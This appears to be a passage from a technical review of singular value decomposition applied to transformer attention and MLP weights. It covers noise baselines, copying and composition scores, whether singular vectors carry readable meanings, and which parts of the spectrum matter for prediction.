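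Kobayashi and colleagues then trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay on the attention weights alone. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. For an untrained head of this shape, that share would be about 93%. Stronger decay clearly lowered it for both the OV and QK matrices.

Attention decay had little effect on prediction. With the MLP decay fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at a strength of 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The spectrum of a low-rank head may therefore depend much more on a training setting than on what the task requires.

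### A model in which outliers are learned features

For a much simpler kind of attention, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, calculate the whole spectrum. Their model has one head, whose query and key matrices are identical, and it learns to imitate a target attention matrix from sequences of random Gaussian tokens. After training with weight decay, the spectrum of the learned matrix is the same as the result of this recipe:

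1. Take the target matrix and add random noise of size δ, which depends on the amount of training data.
2. Subtract a number ε, set by the strength of the weight decay, from every eigenvalue.
3. Replace negative eigenvalues with zero and rescale the rest.

With little data, most eigenvalues are zero. As the data increase, some become nonzero, and then outliers separate from the rest and approach the target's eigenvalues. If the strengths of the target directions follow a power law, the model learns the strongest first, and the learned spectrum can develop a heavy tail. Simulations with 100 to 400 dimensions agree closely with the predictions. Boncoraglio and colleagues call their result a claim rather than a theorem because they only sketch the proof.

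When the test error is small and the target's eigenvalues decay quickly enough, each outlier in this model corresponds to a learned target direction, and the bulk is noise. This shows how the usual reading of outliers could be right, but the result depends on a target that the head can represent and on inputs with no structure of their own.

In most GPT-2 small heads, the weakest directions have stayed near the noise level instead of falling to zero as they do in the model's solutions. Some heads in GPT-2 medium and Pythia may be closer to those solutions. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports that their largest squared singular values are millions of times their smallest, so the weakest singular values are at least a thousand times smaller than the strongest. Weight decay could explain these large ratios, but the post does not settle whether they are a numerical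 artefact.

### Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding

Layer normalisation gains scale a head's input, so the QK matrix that a running head applies is not exactly W_QᵀW_K. Folding in the gains, as Elhage and colleagues describe, makes the QK matrix G W_QᵀW_K G and the OV matrix W_O W_V G, where G is a diagonal matrix of gains.

Uneven gains widen the spectrum. If half of the gains were 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the participation ratio of a random GPT-2 head would fall from 0.86 to 0.79 of the head dimension, even though the query and key weights have no structure. A noise baseline for a folded matrix should therefore include the same gains. Layer normalisation also divides each token's vector by a measure of its size, but this only rescales that token's scores and does not change the shape of the spectrum.

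A larger problem is that rotary position encoding, which LLaMA, Pythia and many other models use, gives each head a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. It splits the query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The plain product W_QᵀW_K applies only at distance zero, when a token attends to itself.

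The spectrum can change with distance. Suppose a head has two inner dimensions, its query and key matrices both have singular values of 3 and 1, and their strong directions coincide. The QK matrix then has singular values of 9 and 1. After a quarter turn, the strong direction of each matrix meets the weak direction of the other, and both singular values are 3. Published QK spectra of LLaMA and Pythia models therefore describe one distance out of many, unless their authors include the rotations. (Random Gaussian factors stay random when rotated, so the noise baseline is the same at every distance.)

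Rotary encoding also restricts the changes of basis R that leave a head's behaviour unchanged. In general, R can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates. This also weakens the balancing argument, which still implies that the query and key weights have equal total size for each pair but no longer guarantees that their spectra are equal. The OV matrix has neither problem because rotary encoding does not act on values.

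### Eigenvalues and copying scores

Singular values cannot show whether a head copies or suppresses a token, because a matrix and its negative have the same singular values. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues instead. They multiply the OV matrix by the model's embedding on one side and its unembedding on the other. The resulting matrix shows how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model do significant copying.

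The baseline for this reading is a random head, whose eigenvalues are as likely to be positive as negative. This is because a random head is as likely as the same head with its sign reversed, and reversing the sign of a head reverses the sign of its eigenvalues. The symmetry holds even if the embedding and unembedding are fully trained. Elhage et al. compare their heads with Ginibre matrices, which are square matrices of independent Gaussian entries, and find that randomly initialised heads have a similar distribution of eigenvalues.

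An analyst can express copying as one number by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. For the bare OV matrix of an untrained head with 64 dimensions, the score varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a score of 0.9 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Eigenvalues depend on how the directions a head reads from relate to the directions it writes to. In an untrained head the two sets are almost unrelated, and the largest eigenvalue is only about half the size of the smallest nonzero singular value. Training can align the two sets of directions, which makes the eigenvalues large and positive, without changing any singular value. A head can therefore copy strongly even if its singular values match the noise baseline.

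Positive eigenvalues do not prove copying, as Elhage et al. acknowledge. For example, a two-token matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1) has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, but the second token lowers its own score by 1. Other possible measures, such as the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's, also suggested copying in these heads.

### Composition scores

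Heads in different layers can work together when a later head reads what an earlier one has written. Elhage and colleagues measure how much the keys of a later head depend on an earlier head with the score

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖),

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the energy. Similar scores exist for queries and values. By default, they subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

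For two unrelated heads in a 768-dimensional stream, the score averages about 1/√768, or 0.036. Subtracting this average corrects for the width of the stream, but the highest possible score also depends on the spectra. Two heads that share all 64 directions, with equal strength in each, score 0.125, while two heads dominated by a single shared direction can approach 1. The score is therefore biased towards heads with concentrated spectra.

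How much scores vary by chance also depends on the spectra. Among unrelated pairs of heads with one dominant direction each, about one pair in twenty would score above 0.07, while pairs with flat spectra would almost never score that high. Randomly rotating each trained matrix would give a better baseline than generating new random matrices, because rotation keeps the spectrum and changes only the directions.

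The main finding in a two-layer model was that several second-layer heads build their keys from one first-layer head that attends to the previous token. These second-layer heads, called induction heads, find an earlier copy of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and predict that this token will come next. Their relevant QK term and OV circuit also have strongly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying require. The positive eigenvalues are additional evidence because a large composition score alone would not produce them.

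The original diagram of composition scores was wrong because the software changed the order of the matrices in a product to save time. This error is easy to repeat. Swapping two square matrices leaves the eigenvalues of their product unchanged, but it can change the singular values and therefore the energy. For example, let A have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Then AB is zero, but BA equals A and has a singular value of 1. The corrected diagram still shows the connection to the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

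### A claim of rank collapse

Reversing the order of the factors also complicates a study of latent attention, a technique from the DeepSeek models that saves memory by computing keys and values from a small compressed vector. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA models with 130 million parameters using ordinary attention and two forms of latent attention. They report that rank collapses in the middle layers with ordinary attention, and that the decoupled form of latent attention, which shares a rotary component across all heads, largely avoids this collapse.

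The study analyses W_Q W_Kᵀ, divided by the number of inputs to the projection, for all heads of a layer together. Each head's block of this matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the head's QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, but different singular values. A change of basis inside the head alters the block's singular values without altering the model. The other blocks compare the queries of one head with the keys of another, which the model never does. The measurements therefore do not directly show the rank of any head's attention.

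The noise baseline is also unsuitable. Jha and Reagen use the noise edge for a single matrix, which their formula puts at 4 for ordinary attention. If the weights had variance one, the squared singular values of a noise product of this shape would reach 6.75, and about 47 of the 768 would exceed 4. Jha and Reagen count 60 to 65 outliers, which hold about 70% of the energy. In noise, the values above 4 hold about 30%, so the trained matrix does seem more concentrated. However, the formula has no term for the scale of the weights, so unless the software rescales them, larger weights alone would also raise the count.

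Some of the reported numbers cannot all be right:

- The latent versions have an inner width of 32, so their stable rank cannot exceed 32. The study reports about 45 for one of them.
- For ordinary attention, the largest value is about 2 above the edge. With an edge at 4, it would be 1.5 times the edge, but the study gives a ratio of 1.2.
- The stable rank of the decoupled version is about 5 in one plot, or 16% of the maximum. A heatmap is said to show more than 60%.

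The layer-by-layer stable ranks for ordinary attention are easier to interpret because they do not depend on the scale of the weights. They are around 120 in the first few layers, close to the noise value of 114, and fall below about 20 after layer 5. If these measurements are correct, a few directions do dominate W_Q W_Kᵀ in the later layers.

NYU's *Random matrix analysis reveals capacity bottlenecks in transformer multi-head attention*, a short summary for the public, repeats the collapse after five layers and the 60% figure but does not mention how well the models predict text. Ordinary attention reached a perplexity of 26.89 and decoupled latent attention 26.86, so the supposed collapse did not visibly hurt prediction. The other latent version had the highest reported stable rank but a worse perplexity than either, 27.72.

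## Whether singular vectors have readable meanings

Many singular vectors of a language model's weight matrices are directions in the residual stream, and the tokens that lie furthest along such a direction can suggest what it represents. In 2022 the two researchers who made the disputed GPT-2-medium plot read hundreds of these token lists and found a clear theme in most of them. The lists are good evidence that trained matrices contain meaningful directions, but weaker evidence that the singular vectors are those directions, because other directions in the same matrix might give equally clear lists.

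### From a direction to a list of tokens

At its last step, GPT-2 takes the dot product of the residual stream with a stored vector for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. Tokens with high scores become likely continuations. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, used the same step to translate weights into tokens without running the model. The 2022 study applied it to singular vectors:

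1. Decompose an OV matrix or an MLP matrix.
2. Take the singular vectors on the side that faces the residual stream. For an up-projection these are the input directions, for a down-projection the output directions. An OV matrix faces the stream on both sides.
3. Multiply each vector by the matrix of token vectors, which gives one score per token.
4. Sort the tokens by score and look for a theme at the top of the list.

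Here is the calculation for a made-up stream with two dimensions and the singular vector (0.8, 0.6):

| Token | Token vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| fire | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| flame | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| the | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| ice | (−2, −1) | −2.2 |

The method ignores layer normalisation and biases. It also treats every direction as if it went straight to the last step, although later layers can transform what an early layer writes. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how much this matters in Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They took singular vectors of blocks of columns, added each one to the residual stream, and compared the resulting change in token scores with the projection's predictions. For down-projections, the rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last. A token list from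 an early layer may therefore reveal little about what the direction does, even if the list has a theme.

### What the lists contained

In one head of GPT-2-medium's block 22, different singular vectors corresponded to words about writing, recording, newspapers and social media. Another head in the same block had vectors for fire and ice, rain, and dogs, with no common theme. The researchers estimated that in the later blocks, 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors were highly interpretable.

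They checked this estimate on MLP matrices in two ways. First, they labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, accepting a list if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme and rejecting it if it mixed several. Second, they had GPT-3 propose a theme or report that there was none, then used a second prompt to check the proposal.

| | Labels by hand | Labels by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
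| Matrices | up-projections | up- and down-projections |
| Vectors per matrix | first 40 | first 30 |
| Trend with depth | more readable in later blocks | often from 40–50% up to 80–90% |
| Trend along the spectrum | first vector unreadable, middle ones best, then a decline | about 70–80% throughout |

The researchers called the disagreement in the last row a major inconsistency. Their GPT-3 prompt may partly explain it. One of its worked examples was a list of very common words and punctuation marks, labelled as sharing a theme (prepositions). The first singular vector usually produces this kind of list, which the human labellers rejected.

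The prompt example does not explain why only the hand labels declined further along the spectrum. The researchers noticed that GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. If GPT-3 accepted every meaningful list and half of the meaningless ones, a set in which 50% of lists were meaningful would appear to have 75%. The researchers could have measured this error for both GPT-3 and the humans by mixing in unmarked lists from random directions.

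The first singular vector mostly tracked token frequency, with the most common tokens at one end and the least common at the other. Brown, who had decomposed image networks in a similar way, also found the top direction less readable than the rest. In one of those networks, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. Directions with large singular values may often represent features that many inputs share, which makes them useful to the network but hard to name.

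MLP directions with smaller singular values, beyond about the 100th of 1024, were mostly unreadable. The researchers left open whether these directions carry little meaning or have meanings that a token list cannot show.

### Controls for readability

As a control, the researchers applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This rules out the possibility that a reader can find a theme in any list of tokens. But because the control replaces the whole matrix, it shows only that training put meaningful directions into the matrix, not that the singular vectors are more readable than other directions the head writes to. The result would be the same if all of those directions were readable.

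A head's top ten output directions span a ten-dimensional space that also contains every mixture of them. If one direction favours words about fire and another favours words about dogs, a direction halfway between them gives a list that is half fire and half dogs. The labellers' rule would reject that list, so in this case the singular vectors do separate the themes. But if all ten directions concern organisations of some kind, a mixture of them would also give a list of organisations, and there would be no reason to prefer the singular vectors to the mixtures.

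The following controls would tell these cases apart:

| Control | What it keeps | What a higher score for singular vectors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | the matrix's shape | The matrix has learned something |
| Random directions drawn with the same spread as the token vectors | clusters already present in the vocabulary | The themes do not come from the vocabulary alone |
| Random directions in the span of the top ten singular vectors | the space the head writes to | Singular vectors are clearer than typical directions in that space |
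| Random rotation of those ten vectors | the same space, and right angles between directions | The singular vectors divide the space better than another complete set |

The last two need many draws because some random mixtures would pass the test by leaning towards a single theme. A random mixture of ten directions typically gives one direction a weight of about 0.6.

The researchers also looked informally at the token lists of individual MLP neurons and found that most had no single theme. This suggests that singular vectors are easier to interpret than neurons, but it doesn't compare them with rotated singular vectors. Dar and colleagues split each attention head into one term per inner dimension, without using singular vectors, and found that the paired vectors in a term tended to favour related tokens. A change of basis inside the head would alter these terms without changing what the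 head does, so some meaningful structure is visible even in a fairly arbitrary set of directions.

### Nearly equal singular values

The dispute over the GPT-2-medium plot raised the problem that equal singular values leave their singular vectors undetermined. To see why, suppose two values both equal σ, so that this part of the matrix is σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Define new vectors halfway between the old ones:

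a = (u₁ + u₂)/√2,  b = (u₁ − u₂)/√2,  c = (v₁ + v₂)/√2,  d = (v₁ − v₂)/√2.

Multiplying out gives acᵀ + bdᵀ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, because the cross terms cancel. The new vectors have length one, a is at right angles to b, and c is at right angles to d, so they are an equally valid decomposition. For example, the singular vectors of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) can be the two axes, the two diagonals, or any other pair at right angles.

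Unequal values do determine the vectors, but a small error can turn them a long way if the gap is small. Take a matrix with rows (5.1, 0) and (0, 4.9), whose singular vectors lie along the axes, and add 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries. The vectors turn by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (5.1 − 4.9) = 1,

so θ is 22.5 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 7 and 3, the same error would turn them by only 1.4 degrees.

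If a head's singular values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, as in that plot, adding independent noise a tenth the size of a typical entry to each entry of the matrix would rotate the first singular vector by less than one degree and the last by about ten. The reply that the singular values were spaced widely enough is therefore fair for small random errors.

Changing the order of the training examples could disturb the weights much more than that, and in a non-random way. Comparing the token lists of one head at neighbouring checkpoints late in training would show whether its themes persist. If they do not, the span of a group of vectors may still be stable, and an analyst could interpret the group as a whole.

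### Opposite signs and non-orthogonal features

Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the term σuvᵀ unchanged, so software may return either version. In the toy vocabulary above, reversing the singular vector moves "ice" from the bottom of the list to the top. Both ends are equally valid, because the input can point either way along v and the head then writes in the corresponding direction along u. An analyst should therefore read both ends, but this makes it more likely that at least one will look themed by chance. If each end of a meaningless direction independently has a 30% chance of looking themed, 51% of such directions will have at least one themed end.

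The fire-and-ice head shows why both ends can matter. The researchers removed one singular direction at a time by subtracting its term from the matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction lowered the probability of that word much more than removing other directions did, while removing a direction associated with ice raised it. This is causal evidence that the labels predict something about the head. However, the edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, and the researchers compared it only with removing the head's other singular vectors.

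A more basic limitation is that singular vectors must be orthogonal. A matrix of rank 64 has 64 pairs of singular vectors with nonzero singular values, so there are at most 128 ends to read. Networks may represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The singular value decomposition cannot return all of these directions, because it has too few vectors and they cannot overlap.

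If a matrix stores two overlapping features, its singular vectors may match neither. Suppose the matrix is wwᵀ + zzᵀ, where w and z are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, with w representing journals and z representing newspapers. The singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. The first singular vector lies midway between w and z, so its list mixes journals and newspapers. The second has journals at one end and newspapers at the other. The 2022 study often found that a head had one broad theme, with each singular vector covering some aspect or contrast within it. Overlapping features could produce this pattern even if the network stores each aspect separately.

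When three equally strong features lie at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions, both singular values equal 1.5. Any two perpendicular directions can then serve as the singular vectors, even though the features have fixed directions.

One of the researchers accepted that the decomposition could not recover densely packed features, but suggested that it might find an average of related ones. Such an average would still help locate topics in a network, but using it to remove one feature might also damage the related ones.

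### Channels between attention heads

A direction can have a clear function without producing a readable list. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified a mover head, which copies a name to the output, and several inhibition heads, which stop the mover head from attending to the repeated name.

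Composition scores for whole heads were too noisy to reveal these known connections, so Merullo and colleagues split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 singular terms and scored each term against the mover head's QK matrix. In most cases one or two terms stood out. One head's best term scored five standard deviations above that head's average. If the mover head read from a single direction unrelated to the singular vectors, the highest of 64 scores would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. The alignment therefore looks better than chance. Comparing the scores with those of rotated terms would test this directly.

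Setting the strongest term's singular value to zero reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14% in all but one of the inhibition heads. Replacing a head's output with different multiples of the singular vector had a larger effect. Multiples at one end of the range made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples at the other end made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. Doing the same with random heads or other singular terms did not have this effect.

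Interventions on a chosen direction can mislead, because they can activate pathways that the model does not normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal between pairs of nearly identical prompts. They compared the results with published ones for a baseline direction and a direction optimised for this task.

| Direction | Reduction in the preference for the original name | Predictions that switched |
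|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −8% | 0% |
| Singular directions | 97.5% | 35% |
| Optimised direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

This is stronger evidence than a token list. Merullo and colleagues chose the singular directions from the weights, but they still came close to a direction optimised for the purpose. The signal represents a position in the sentence, not a topic, so a list of tokens would probably not have revealed it.

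The same mechanism seems to help the model find a missing item in a list. With three objects, moving the signal to a chosen point in a three-dimensional space raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. Merullo and colleagues used the position of the correct answer to choose the point, so the result demonstrates control over the model, not a practical improvement.

The method did not find a low-dimensional channel for the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads. It also relied on an unusually well-studied model, where researchers already knew which heads to examine.

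### When singular vectors match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why this kind of alignment should occur. They built a small model in which every token is a sum of known features, and trained an attention head to attend when particular pairs of features were present. Training could change both the head and the directions that represent the features.

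With 20 features in ten dimensions and one relevant pair, the head's first pair of singular vectors matched that pair of features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 20 pairs matched. The relevant features had become orthogonal to the others, because overlap between features increases the model's error in reconstructing them. Singular vectors are orthogonal to each other, so they can fit such features well. Franco and colleagues also prove that a single relevant pair aligns with the singular vectors exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if their overlaps are small enough.

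The 20 pairs all had different target strengths, which kept the singular values apart. Equal strengths could have left the singular vectors undetermined. When the number of relevant features exceeded the head dimension, some features shared a singular vector, but most vectors still aligned with a feature.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction in Pythia-160M. The attention score between a query token r and a key token s is a sum over singular terms:

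score = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s).

If a few features determine the score and the singular vectors match them, a few terms should account for most of it. Franco and colleagues applied this sum to the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the others. They measured how evenly the terms contribute with

S = (mean of |termₖ|)² / (mean of termₖ²),

which is 1 if all terms have equal size and 1/64 if only one of 64 is nonzero. Random directions with equal singular values give about 0.4, because each term is then the product of two roughly Gaussian numbers.

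In heads known to take part in the name task, S fell during training. The decline disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, so low rank or an uneven spectrum alone does not explain the concentration. They also report that one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full score. That number is less informative because negative terms cancel part of the total. For 64 random terms with a typical positive sum, the largest two or three would often reach that sum too.

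Their rotation is a much better control than a Gaussian matrix, but it changes the matrix and therefore the attention scores. A stricter test would keep the matrix and change only how it is split. Write the QK matrix as

(UΣ^½R)(RᵀΣ^½Vᵀ),

where U and V contain the singular vectors, Σ the singular values, and R is any 64 × 64 rotation. The rotations cancel, so every attention score stays the same, but the columns of the first factor and the rows of the second give 64 new terms. If the singular terms were consistently more concentrated than these, that would be evidence for the singular vectors themselves.

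Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that the vectors inside a real model tend to cluster around a few common directions, and that some singular vectors may align with those directions instead of with features. In two earlier studies, Franco and Crovella used singular vectors to trace how heads pass signals to each other. Franco and colleagues cite experiments from those studies as evidence that some of these signals affect the model's performance.

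### Selecting directions for a task

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for the singular directions that GPT-2 small needs for three tasks: the name task, choosing a pronoun, and predicting a number larger than an earlier one. They gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible.

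| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, full model → selected directions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 79% → 70% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 77% → 75% | 86% |
| Larger numbers | 4.8% | – | 33% |

The pronoun result is impressive, but an exact match of 33% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that pruning had minimal impact on the larger-number task. Except in the QK matrices, the procedure also feeds the other directions activations from a similar prompt with a different answer, rather than deleting them. The selected directions therefore carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, while the rest of the network still supplies grammar and context.

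Ahmad and colleagues then interpreted directions inside one of the mover heads. The seventh direction separated people from actions, with average activations of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responded to names. The first direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a sequence than to later ones, making it another top direction with a very general role.

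The learned selection preserved predictions better than choosing the largest singular values or choosing at random. All three methods choose from the same singular vectors, so the comparison shows that the learned selection works but doesn't test whether singular vectors are the best directions to select from. Training the same selection weights on a rotated set of vectors would test this. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the link between singular directions and meaningful subroutines lacks a formal justification.

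### MLP units and learned alternatives

Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply singular value decomposition to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, an ICML spotlight paper. They call each singular term a detector-effector unit, because it detects a pattern along one direction and writes along another, and they measure each unit's direct causal contribution to the model's predictions. They report that their method is orders of magnitude faster than methods that require training a separate model, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them.

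The speed is a practical advantage. The units also add up exactly to the original matrix, but so do the terms of any exact decomposition, including a rotated one. MLPs apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. An input direction of the up-projection usually affects many neurons, and the nonlinearity can mix its effect with those of other directions before the down-projection, so units that are independent within one matrix may not be independent across the whole MLP.

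*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) extends the approach beyond language models. It decomposes the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and assigns concepts to their singular vectors without using a dataset.

Manvi and Tajreen question whether decomposing the whole matrix at once finds the most useful directions. They cut each matrix into blocks of columns, decomposed each block separately, and measured what share of the layer's actual output energy lay along each direction. In the attention-output matrix of layer 18, directions from the blocks averaged 38.3%, against 10.2% for directions from the whole matrix. In the down-projection of layer 12, the averages were 12.2% for the blocks and 1.5% for the whole matrix.

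These averages do not show that the blocks capture more of the output, because the block directions overlap heavily and their shares count the same energy several times. With the paper's default settings, each method uses eight directions for the attention-output matrix. Shares along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than 100%, so eight singular vectors of one matrix can average at most 12.5%. Their average is 10.2%, so together they capture about 82% of the output energy. The shares of the block directions add up to 306%, which is possible only because of the overlap. A fair comparison would measure the energy in the space each set spans. Manvi and Tajreen also point out that a direction with high energy need not have a meaning a person can name.

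Another approach learns the pieces of a weight matrix instead of requiring them to be orthogonal. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained such a decomposition on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and describes many of the pieces as highly interpretable. The method evaluates the pieces by ablating them, so it uses the network's behaviour as well as its weights. It is slower than a singular value decomposition, which needs no training. To test whether the extra computation gives clearer directions, one labeller could label examples from singular vectors, rotated singular vectors and learned pieces of the same matrices, without knowing which examples came from which.

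## Whether large singular values are the ones that matter

Researchers who interpret or compress a weight matrix usually start with its largest singular values. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes the first few terms of the decomposition as the "most important parts" of the matrix, because they give the best low-rank approximation. But a direction's effect on the network also depends on how large a component the inputs have along it. Experiments that delete parts of the spectrum show that small singular values can matter too.

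### Weighting the spectrum by the inputs

A single term σuvᵀ turns an input x into an output of length σ·|v·x|, the singular value times the size of the input along v. Here is a made-up matrix with two directions:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the matrix's energy | 90% | 10% |
| Typical input along the direction | 0.5 | 4 |
| Typical output | 1.5 | 4 |
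| Share of the output's energy | 12% | 88% |

Keeping only the larger singular value would preserve 90% of the matrix's energy and lose 88% of its output.

The remedy is to include the inputs in the decomposition. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together, and let C^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is C. If W′ replaces W, the average squared error in the outputs (apart from a constant shift) equals the energy of (W − W′)C^½. The best replacement of rank k follows in four steps:

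1. Run the network on sample data and compute C.
2. Decompose WC^½ instead of W.
3. Keep the k largest terms.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of C^½.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank k has a smaller average output error on such inputs. In the example, WC^½ has singular values of 4 and 1.5, so the two directions swap order.

When the inputs are correlated, weighting changes the directions as well as their order. Suppose W stretches the two axes by 3 and 1, and every input is a multiple of (1, 1). Every output is a multiple of (3, 1), so W acts like a rank-one matrix on these inputs. Dropping its smaller singular value loses 10% of the output energy, but the rank-one matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5) gives exactly the same outputs as W.

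Real transformers seem to be in a similar position. Staats and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yu and Wu as finding that a transformer's features, the vectors that pass through it, are often low-rank while its weights are not. This still fits the evidence, since much of a typical weight spectrum is close to noise. Many later methods for compressing language models also choose what to cut based on the resulting error in a layer's outputs.

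A weighted spectrum needs its own noise baseline, computed from the measured C and a random W. If 77 of 768 input directions hold 90% of the input variance, the top 77 terms of WC^½ will hold about 90% or more of its energy even when W is random. A steep weighted spectrum may therefore reflect the inputs more than the weights.

### Departures from noise at both ends

In the final version of their paper (NeurIPS 2025), Staats and colleagues use the Marchenko–Pastur law as the prediction for a matrix that contains no information. In BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, they find clear departures from it among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

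Singular values can fall below the noise range only if the matrix is not square, because the range for a square matrix starts at zero. The table shows where Staats and colleagues reported outliers in block 10 of two of the models in the February 2025 version of their paper.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | large end | large end |
| Key, value | large end | both ends |
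| Attention-output | neither end | neither end |
| Up-projection | both ends | both ends |
| Gate-projection | not in this model | both ends |
| Down-projection | both ends | no small outliers |

In all three models, query matrices contrast with attention-output matrices, which Staats and colleagues interpret as a sign that query matrices learn more. Part of the contrast could also come from stacking a layer's heads into one matrix. Suppose all 16 heads in a Pythia-410M block respond with strength 1 to the same input direction, in units where the noise edge of the whole matrix is 2. Each head's own spectrum can look like noise, but the stacked matrix stretches that direction by √16 = 4. The outlier would be real, but it would mean that the heads share an input direction, not that any one of them responds unusually strongly.

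Staats and colleagues found that singular vectors at both extremes of a BERT spectrum match the main directions of the inputs, and the same match appears in Pythia and Llama. Overlap was measured as a singular vector's largest dot product with an eigenvector of C, the covariance matrix of the inputs. It was high for singular values outside the noise range and low for those inside it.

The pattern varies with depth. In block 15 of Pythia, the singular vectors with the largest singular values in the attention-output matrix overlap with the inputs, and those with the smallest singular values in the down-projection do not.

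The pattern of overlap also takes time to develop. After only 1,000 updates, the largest singular values of every matrix type in Pythia's block 10 overlapped with the inputs. The attention-output matrix later lost much of this overlap. In the down-projection matrix, the smallest singular values began to overlap with the inputs only late in training.

### How a small singular value can carry information

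Staats and colleagues point out that every singular value of a non-square matrix starts well above zero, so training can make a direction matter by shrinking its singular value relative to the others. In the final version of the paper, they propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how singular vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

A small singular value can matter more than a larger one if the inputs vary a lot along its direction. An untrained 3072 × 768 up-projection stretches a typical input direction by about 1, in units where the noise range runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose the inputs vary ten times as much along one direction as along the others, and training reduces the response to that direction to 0.3 to keep it from dominating the output. The matrix now has a singular value of 0.3 or less, which is below the noise range.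 But the direction still contributes 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the output, compared with about 1 for an ordinary direction, so setting that singular value to zero would do more harm than removing one from the middle of the spectrum.

In a square matrix, the same adjustment would be invisible in the spectrum because noise already produces values of that size.

### Removing one tenth of the spectrum at a time

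To test which parts a model uses, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type and measured the increase in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every matrix type. For the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did progressively less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

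The ten groups contain equal numbers of singular values but very unequal amounts of energy. In a 1:4 noise matrix, the largest tenth holds about 19% of the energy, a middle tenth about 9% and the smallest tenth about 3%. Removing the largest tenth therefore does damage partly because it changes the weights more. The result for the smallest tenth is more informative, because a smaller change to the weights did more harm. Dewage and colleagues' results from removing values below the noise edge also suggest that a model can depend on values that do not stand out.

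### Before and after fine-tuning

Two earlier studies seemed to disagree about small singular values. According to Staats and colleagues, Hsu and others (2022) found them essential, while Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) improved some results by removing them. Hsu's group had fine-tuned their models before removing these values, and Sharma's group had removed them without further training.

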